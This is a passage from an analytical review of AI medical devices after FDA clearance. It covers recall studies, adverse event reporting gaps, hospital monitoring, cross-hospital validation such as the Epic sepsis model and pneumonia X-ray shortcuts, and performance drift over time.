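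### Recalls and missing validation

Weak devices that get through thin testing might be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this by matching 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some repeatedly, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

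Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If makers recalled 3% of validated devices, they would recall about 8% of otherwise similar devices with no reported validation. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers.

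The recall notices give little support for reading this as evidence of distribution shift, in which untested models fail on new patients. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices, counting corrections as well as removals, and give an example for each device. The examples include low battery life, a cracked probe handle, a faulty lock, flipped images, missing precautions on a label, and lubricating grease in two scanners that left spots on images of the head. One example mentions low sensitivity in a software product, which delayed diagnosis and treatment, but the table doesn't give the reason for it.

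Hardware faults such as the grease problem could also explain Lee's result. A company that adds AI to a scanner may run bench tests but no clinical study. The scanner also has motors, locks and bearings, any of which can lead to a recall. Devices without clinical validation would then have more recalls even if every model worked perfectly. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware.

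Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation to recall or August 2024, whichever came first. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the software-only devices. With other characteristics held constant, the combined devices had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of software-only devices (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66), where hazard is the rate at which recalls occur among devices not yet recalled.

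Missing validation mattered much less in this analysis. In the raw data, makers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated one-year risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the two intervals overlapped almost entirely. Devices whose files did not mention a study had 1.39 times the hazard of devices with one, but the interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, or no difference. Ren and colleagues count this as a risk factor because their threshold is an 80% probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.

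They may have adjusted for too much. The model included problems that users and makers had reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, then holding them constant removes part of the effect that Ren and colleagues wanted to measure. Their method also deliberately shrinks weak effects towards zero, and with only 43 recalled devices, there was little data to counteract this. The link between missing validation and recalls could therefore be real, but it is much less certain than the figure of 2.8 suggests, and neither study can connect it to a change in patients or data.

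Recalls also depend on someone finding the fault. Large public companies may recall more devices partly because they have more customers and more staff to investigate complaints. A model whose sensitivity fell without anyone noticing would count as a success in both studies. So would one whose maker fixed the problem in a routine update, since Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that were not labelled as recalls.

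### How an incident reaches the FDA

The other official record consists of reports about individual events. The FDA receives over two million a year for all medical devices, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The public can search them in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

A report starts when someone notices that a patient was harmed, or nearly harmed, and suspects a device. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital must report a death that may be related to a device to both the FDA and the maker within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the maker, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the maker is. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Doctors' offices are exempt from all these requirements.

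The maker then decides whether the complaint is reportable. It has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. If the event requires urgent action to protect the public, the maker has five working days. The FDA reviews the report and adds it to the database.

This works reasonably well for a pump that stops or a monitor that fails to sound an alarm. Suppose, though, that a hospital sees 200 lung cancers a year and uses a model to mark possible ones on scans. The FDA cleared the model with a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses about 20 cancers a year. After the hospital changes its scanners, sensitivity falls to 80% and the model misses 40. Each of the 40 looks like the kind of miss everyone accepted when they bought the product, and examining a single case could not show whether it was one of the 20 extra misses. If 20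 radiologists share the work, each now encounters two missed cancers a year instead of one.

The misses also surface late. A patient may return a year later with a larger tumour, perhaps to another hospital. A doctor who looks up the old scan will find a nodule that the radiologist overlooked and the report the radiologist signed. No one is required to check whether the software had marked the nodule.

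Loss of calibration is even harder to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily made a mistake, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but somebody has to put the 100 results together to see this, and the form covers only one event at a time. A tool that gives too many false alarms may also go unreported, since doctors can start to ignore it instead of filing a report.

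Babic and colleagues also matched 823 AI devices against the database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app together accounted for 594 of these. They write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in their table the four largest product categories account for about 82%. Either way, most devices had no reports. The same was true in Lin and colleagues' sample, where 655 of 691 devices had none.

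An empty record could mean that a device works well, that few hospitals use it or that nobody connected its errors with it. One can't tell which without knowing how often hospitals use each device. A long record is just as ambiguous. Babic and colleagues warn that the two products with the most reports may simply have makers that are conscientious about reporting. Many of the reports about the glucose meter described user errors, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths in the data involved that meter, but each report either stated that the death was unrelated or gave no sign that the meter had contributed.

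Before a missed diagnosis reaches the database, someone has to discover it and trace it to the product. In one report, a hospital patient had a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, which analyses scans of the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the first result had been wrong. The company investigated and found that one of its human analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

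None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which is the worst gap for a study of distribution shift, and nearly a third had no date. Without locations, an analyst can't check whether errors clustered at one hospital after it bought a new scanner. An older study of 266 reports from six years, summarised in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, attributed 82% of the events to problems with acquiring the data and 11% to the device, including its algorithm. Poor input data could plausibly cause bad output, but these percentages cover only reported events, which would rarely include a gradual decline.

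The FDA accepts much of this criticism and states that the reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it. In March 2026 it launched a new system that was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. That should make searching easier, but the new system will still miss any fall in sensitivity that nobody reported. Babic and colleagues propose that makers also file a quarterly update on any significant change in the training data or in the conditions of use. This would record some shifts directly, but they concede that a maker can report only the changes it knows about.

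### Who checks in hospitals

The reporting system depends on people noticing problems, so it matters whether hospitals look for them. A survey cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* found that, of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% checked for bias. Well-resourced health systems ran these checks significantly more often than small rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. In 2024, 58% of hospitals nationally monitored models after installation, according to a figure cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, which adds that most of these hospitals had no continuous check for drift.

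These percentages probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. In one such survey, described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), a respondent at each hospital states what proportion of its predictive AI has been checked locally for accuracy, checked for bias and monitored after installation. The analysts count the hospital as doing each of these if the answer is "most" or "all". A hospital that compared 50 predictions with outcomes once, two years ago, could give the same answer about accuracy as one that does so every week. The respondent may also not know how often or how thoroughly the checks were done.

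The surveys also cover a different set of products from the FDA's list. Hospitals get many predictive models from their electronic records supplier or build their own, and some of these may never have needed authorisation. Most devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, and a survey of predictive models may provide little evidence of how a radiology department checks its software.

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The group included ten clinical informaticists (who work on the use of data and software in patient care), five specialists in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all discussed drift and expected models to get worse, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for monitoring, even at large academic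 hospitals that build their own models. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then settled on one check a year because it was better than none.

Owens and colleagues use "responsibility vacuum" to mean that several professions help put a model into use, but none regards its upkeep as its job. A machine learning researcher doubted that it was the researcher's role to make sure deployment went well, and suggested the hospital's IT department before deciding that it was too busy with old software. Others mentioned the doctor who sees each prediction, but a legal expert compared relying on that doctor to sending the whole football team off the pitch except the goalkeeper. Nurses may notice that a tool did badly with a certain kind of patient, but each sees only one or two such cases and has no way of knowing that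 colleagues have seen others.

One participant, a computer scientist, had worked in a hospital where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The errors were discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. The participant did not describe the system as AI, but any AI model that used the laboratory's results would have had wrong inputs.

Owens and colleagues blame incentives more than ignorance. Participants described a fear of being "left behind", which pushes hospitals to install new tools before arranging to maintain the old ones. Funding and professional credit go to people who build things. Hospitals that train junior engineers to maintain models then lose them, and their knowledge of those models, to better-paid jobs. Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals may have a legal reason not to look for problems, since institutions are not always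 liable for harms they can claim not to have known about.

The evidence for these motives is uneven. Several participants described the rush to adopt and the loss of staff from their own experience. The argument about liability comes mainly from earlier sociological work on "strategic ignorance", and none of the quoted participants describes a hospital that avoided monitoring to protect itself. The sample was also small. Owens and colleagues found the 21 participants through personal contacts, academic websites and other participants' recommendations. All of them did some academic research, so they probably came from places that think about monitoring more than most. If so, ordinary hospitals may well monitor less.

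Some participants wanted to copy the rules for hospital laboratories. In the United States, each certified laboratory must name a director who is responsible for its tests, and inspectors visit. The laboratory also has to validate a test locally even if the FDA has already approved it. A similar rule for AI would make clear who is responsible. The daily checks would be harder to copy. A laboratory can run a control sample with a known value through its analyser and see immediately whether the reading is wrong. A hospital could rerun a stored set of scans through a fixed model every morning, which would catch a corrupted installation or an unannounced update. But this would not show whether the model still worked well after the hospital's patients had changed, because the stored scans would stay the same.

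## Studies that test the same model in different hospitals

Researchers can measure what the official records leave out by running one model on patients from several hospitals and comparing the results. Some models did much worse at the new hospitals, and others did about as well as their developers had reported. Explaining a gap between two hospitals is harder than measuring it, because the gap can have several causes.

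### What a gap between hospitals can mean

In external validation, researchers run a finished model at a hospital that supplied none of its development data and compare the result with that of the developer's own test. If a developer pools scans from ten hospitals and keeps a random fifth for testing, the test is not external, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) points out, because every hospital in the test set also supplied training data. The test also needs enough patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group.

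A performance gap too large to be chance may come from differences between the patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. After adjustment for differences in patient characteristics, the median AUC in the new data was 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

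A model's performance can also depend on the equipment used. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercially available model on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme, and found that its performance differed considerably between them. The data included only 130 cancers, or about 43 per type of machine on average. If a model finds 80% of 43 cancers, the margin of error on that percentage is about 12 percentage points either way.

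The labels may also differ between hospitals. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52. A model trained on labels from radiologists at one hospital can appear less accurate when radiologists elsewhere label the test images.

Finally, the model may have learned features of the hospital instead of the disease. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have relied almost entirely on these patient and hospital variables.

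### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this last problem in detail. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each of those two hospitals for testing. The Indiana images served only as an external test. The AUCs were:

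| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other hospital. Zech and colleagues also tested a model trained on both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on the two hospitals' images together, much higher than at either hospital alone. The combined AUC was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so a model can rank most pairs in the combined set correctly just by identifying which hospital each image came from.

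Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a ranking that ignored the images and put every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Its AUC was 0.861. In the mixed set, roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. The AUC of a ranking with only two levels is the average of those two shares.

They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at the internal test would have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

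A version of the network trained to identify the hospital correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right helped identify the hospital, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, another version separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model built for one hospital could predict pneumonia partly from where the X-ray was taken.

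The drop between NIH and Mount Sinai probably has other causes. Images from Mount Sinai counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases, too few to detect a modest decline, so the two comparisons that showed no significant drop are weak evidence that performance did not decline.

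External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) notes that in one public data set, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, the treatment for it. A model that detects the tube would do well at any hospital whose archive contains treated patients, but it would miss new patients who don't yet have a tube and most need a diagnosis.

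### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by scoring each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

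With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Different definitions of sepsis account for at least part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The model might therefore have done just as badly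 at Epic's own test sites under the Michigan definition.

Researchers later ran the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). All nine figures come from one study, so differences in research methods probably don't explain the spread.

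Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting as soon as each system switched it on. To compare the systems, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

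| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

This time the results largely matched the developer's figures. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's was lower, by 0.01. The new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins before admission is easier to predict, which would fit the better results at Emory and MetroHealth.

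The thresholds vary far more than the AUCs. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the AUC would not have revealed this. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't measure how it performs untuned. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis. Michigan's AUC also depends on how scores are counted. It is 0.82 if each hospital stay counts once, but 0.72 if every 15-minute score counts separately.

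Another of Epic's models, the Deterioration Index, worked well in other hospitals from the start, at least on average. It predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 15 groups of patients and got an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests, though the individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

### Recent tests of imaging AI

Imaging products show a similar mix. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) pooled 12 studies by different teams of commercial systems that detect bleeding in the head. Average performance was good, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

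*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) tested one product on 940 patients at four centres in two countries. The product ran at the manufacturer's default threshold, with CT scans as the reference standard. Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs ranged from 69% to 91% between centres, and for nodules or masses from 58% to 83%. The researchers treat these differences as descriptive because one centre had only eight patients with a nodule or mass, so each one changed its sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points.

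In the broadest recent comparison, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), 32 institutions on six continents ran 41 research models that outline brain tumours on scans. Most models did well at most institutions but clearly worse at several. The top-ranked model also failed on some scans from institutions that had supplied its training data, so unfamiliar hospitals do not explain all the failures.

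### From the tested hospitals to the next one

A hospital that is about to buy a model wants to know how it will perform there, and results from other hospitals answer this only weakly. Suppose a share p of all hospitals would see the model fall below an acceptable level. If a tester picks n hospitals at random, the chance that the model passes at every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean run of passes leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

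p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes at all five hospitals where it is tested, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of all hospitals where it would fail is 45%, so it could still fail at nearly half of them. With three hospitals, the number of US sites that the FDA's draft guidance suggests may be appropriate, the limit is 63%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 passes in a row.

The size of the differences between hospitals is also informative. With an average AUC of m and a standard deviation of s across k hospitals, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is roughly

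m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a multiplier that grows as k shrinks, and equals 2.78 for five hospitals. Take the first Epic sepsis model and five of the nine hospitals in Patel's table, the ones with the letters C to G. Their AUCs were 0.72, 0.69, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.66, so m is 0.69, s is 0.022 and the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.76. Hospital H came in at 0.60, and A and B at 0.54 and 0.56. Those five hospitals happened to be alike, and a developer who tested only there would have had no sign of it. With all nine, the interval widens to between 0.49 and 0.82, or from useless to good.

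Both calculations assume that the tester picked the hospitals at random, but this almost never happens. Researchers use hospitals that have usable data and staff to prepare it, often academic centres, so the true uncertainty is larger. In an example with many more sites, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. Its average AUC was 0.77 across 24 groups of patients, and the prediction interval for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. Its calibration was even less predictable. In a new group, actual deaths could plausibly be from 23% to 189% of the number the model predicted.

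### Validation before sale or at every hospital

Some researchers conclude that regulators and developers should require testing at more hospitals. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, treats external validation as a primary safety requirement, preferably at several institutions and with results reported for each one. Epic's first sepsis model supports this view, because testing it at nine varied hospitals before release would probably have revealed the differences in performance that researchers found only after hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

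Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that passing external validation is the wrong goal. Researchers tend to choose external data because they are available, and passing tests on a few data sets does not establish that a model is safe elsewhere. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

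They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past patients, then run it in silent mode, where it makes predictions that clinicians don't see. The hospital would tune the model on the results and repeat the validation regularly, because performance can also change within one hospital over the years. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use, but they want more external validation too.

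A local test can find faults that no outside study would. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) evaluated a commercial tool that detects unexpected blood clots in the lungs. The tool did not analyse 1,179 of 5,523 scans, partly because the local set-up did not at first send it certain types of heart and vessel scan. The unanalysed scans included those of three patients with clots.

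The same study shows why local validation takes so much data and labour. Among the 4,344 scans that the tool did analyse, only 32 showed a clot, and it found 21 of them, a sensitivity of 66% (95% confidence interval about 48% to 80%). To reach 100 cases, the lower end of the rule of thumb, a hospital would need some 13,600 scans and would have to establish the right answer for each. Tuning needs even more data. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters to adapt the second sepsis model. A small hospital with 7,000 encounters a year would need five years of records, and its doctors may have treated the earlier patients differently.

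Local validation also comes too late for the regulator, who has to decide before any hospital has bought the device. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) takes the more practical position that validation should match the planned use. A hospital that builds a model for itself can start with its own data and a silent trial, while a model meant for many hospitals needs testing at other institutions. This seems right for commercial devices, since external validation can expose shortcuts and unstable calibration before sale. A modest local check can then catch bad thresholds and missing scans.

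In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, Coleman (2026) warns against "mandating an ineffective remedy". Coleman argues that independent certification would need large, varied and expertly labelled data for every type of device, and that the cost could make certified devices too expensive for rural hospitals. The certificate would also describe a device's performance at only one moment, and would not show whether the device suits a particular patient. The argument about a single moment is strong, and the one about small samples of hospitals makes it stronger. But Coleman does not estimate the cost of certification, and an imperfect test can still keep some bad models off the market.

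Coleman prefers a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis. It would compare each patient's image with the images used to train and test the device, and warn the doctor if the image looked very different from them. The doctor could then choose not to use the device, seek a second check or give the device's answer less weight. The tool could also flag images from an unfamiliar scanner. It would be cheaper for small hospitals if one piece of software could serve many devices.

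Nobody has shown that the warnings would identify the patients for whom a device is wrong. The brain tumour models failed on some scans from familiar institutions, and a change in prevalence can make most alarms false even if no image looks unusual. Coleman accepts that an unusual image does not predict an error and that the tool's thresholds need empirical testing. The paper suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, whose 1,380 facilities could supply enough varied patients to compare the warnings with the devices' mistakes.

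## Studies that follow models over time

Local validation measures how a model performs on a hospital's past patients. To find out how long that performance lasts, researchers keep the model fixed, score it again every month or year, and compare the scores. Some studies follow a system that doctors use. Others train a model on old records up to some date and test it on the years after. This second approach is cheaper and can cover far more patients, but it may miss problems that come with live use, such as late laboratory results and changes in how staff respond to the predictions.

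### Four deployed systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four live systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and system B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, mainly from laboratory results, and system D uses features of CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during follow-up.

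Kopanitsa compared results from validation before launch, the first six months of use (early deployment), and the months after that (mature deployment). The table lists them in that order.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
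| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D (scan features) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four systems got worse on all three measures. In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 within six months while the AUC fell by only 0.01, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen almost no decline. In system D, by contrast, the AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four, while the calibration slope fell the least.

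These figures are harder to interpret for a patient because Kopanitsa doesn't state whether the slope was held at 1 when estimating the intercept. If it was, an intercept of −0.36 means that System A overstated the odds of transfer by about 43% on average. If the slope and intercept came from the same fit, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, but one with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 13%. The system would then have understated the risk of everyone below a predicted 22%, which would be most patients on a ward where about 9% need intensive care. The system had lost calibration either way, but a hospital would need to know the direction of the error before adjusting a threshold.

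Kopanitsa also examined what accompanied the decline, recording for each month the share of expected inputs that were missing when the model ran, how late the data arrived, which inputs were available at all, and the make-up of the patient population. The calibration slope tended to be lower in months with more missing inputs, with standardised regression coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. The coefficients for data delay ranged from −0.08 to −0.35, and only System C's was indistinguishable from zero. Those for patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

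This suggests that the systems got worse more because of how the hospital recorded and delivered data than because its patients changed. If so, hospitals could detect problems sooner by tracking missing inputs, which they can count immediately, than by waiting for confirmed outcomes, which took up to three days for System A and two to eight weeks for System C.

The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. Each system contributed only 18 to 24 monthly values, and any two quantities that drift steadily for two years will be correlated. The pooled analysis included a term for time, which helps with steady trends. Kopanitsa also found that changes in missing data and delay tended to come before the loss of calibration. But a new records system could first delay the laboratory results and later change how staff record outcomes, in which case the delay would predict the decline without causing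 it.

The four systems are also not fully independent. They belong to one organisation and may share its networks and laboratories, so a single fault could have harmed several of them at once. Kopanitsa found that the associations held when any one system was left out, but this doesn't rule out a fault shared by all four. Because the systems are anonymous, nobody can look for the same decline at other hospitals that use the same products.

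How staff responded to the predictions may also explain part of the decline. Systems A and B, which put patients on an escalation list or sent an alert, lost more calibration than C and D, which only displayed a result. If an alert leads to treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possibility but did not model it, and cautions against treating the rates of decline as universal.

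### Why calibration often moves first

Long before Kopanitsa's study, researchers had seen calibration fail sooner than discrimination. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) tested seven types of model that predicted death within 30 days and hospital-acquired acute kidney injury in patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. All kept their discrimination but lost calibration, though random forests and neural networks lost less than regression models. Van Calster and colleagues report that the kidney injury models were developed on admissions from 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

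A fall in incidence alone can do this, as in the earlier example of the two clinics. Here it would multiply every patient's odds by about 0.79, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of about 16.5%, while the AUC would stay the same.

EuroSCORE, a simple regression score that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a more extreme example. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the score predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Predicted risk rose while the actual death rate fell, presumably because care improved, so the ratio of predicted to actual deaths increased from 1.4 to 2.7.

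Under van Amsterdam's rule, prognostic models like these should show the opposite pattern, with stable calibration and a changing AUC. The rule assumes that only the mix of patients changes, but over ten years treatment changes too, so the same inputs imply a different risk.

The scales of the two measures also make calibration look more sensitive. Suppose a model's scores, in log-odds, form bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the condition, and that the width stays the same. If the model then gets worse at separating the two groups, the slope β and the AUC fall together according to

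β_new / β_old = Φ⁻¹(AUC_new) / Φ⁻¹(AUC_old)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For System A, a drop in AUC from 0.82 to 0.78 gives 0.772/0.915, or 0.84. The slope should therefore go from 1.01 to about 0.85 just because the ranking got worse. It actually went to 0.71, so roughly half of its fall reflects the same loss that the AUC measured, on a scale where the loss looks about four times as large.

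This casts some doubt on the order of events in System A. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC in the first six months runs from 0.79 to 0.82. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.79 would imply a slope of 0.89, almost exactly what Kopanitsa measured. Discrimination and calibration may have declined together, but the decline was easier to see in the slope.

In other data, discrimination fell while calibration hardly changed. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used records of 227,087 heart operations in the UK to train five models on data from 2012–2016 and test them month by month from January 2017 to March 2019. Over those 27 months, the fitted trend in AUC fell by about 0.04 for a neural network, 0.02 for gradient boosting and 0.01 for a random forest. The neural network's average gap between predicted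 and observed risk grew by about 0.0014. This measure is insensitive when fewer than 3% of patients die, since even overstating everyone's risk by half would add only about 0.014, but the observed increase was still small, at about a tenth of that amount.

Dong and colleagues report that every model's AUC declined (P < 0.0001), but such strong evidence is hard to reconcile with the size of the data. With roughly 70 deaths a month, the AUC for a single month has a standard error of about 0.03, so the monthly trend would have a standard error of about 0.0007. The estimated trend was −0.0007 per month for gradient boosting, which chance could easily produce, and −0.0014 for the neural network, which is borderline. The study's very narrow confidence intervals suggest that the small P values may come from resampling the same patients 1,000 times and treating the results as separate observations.

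The study's main measure combines five others into a single score. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer objects that the combined score is hard to interpret because the five measure entirely different things, and questions whether the decline matters clinically. The researchers reply that a single score makes it easier to rank models that do well on different measures. The score may help a hospital choose between models, but the hospital could not use it to find out what had gone wrong with the one it chose.

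### A sudden change after a software upgrade

All these declines looked gradual, at least in monthly and yearly averages. In a breast screening service in north-east Scotland, an AI system's output changed abruptly. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 screening visits from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers used past images, so the program did not affect anyone's care.

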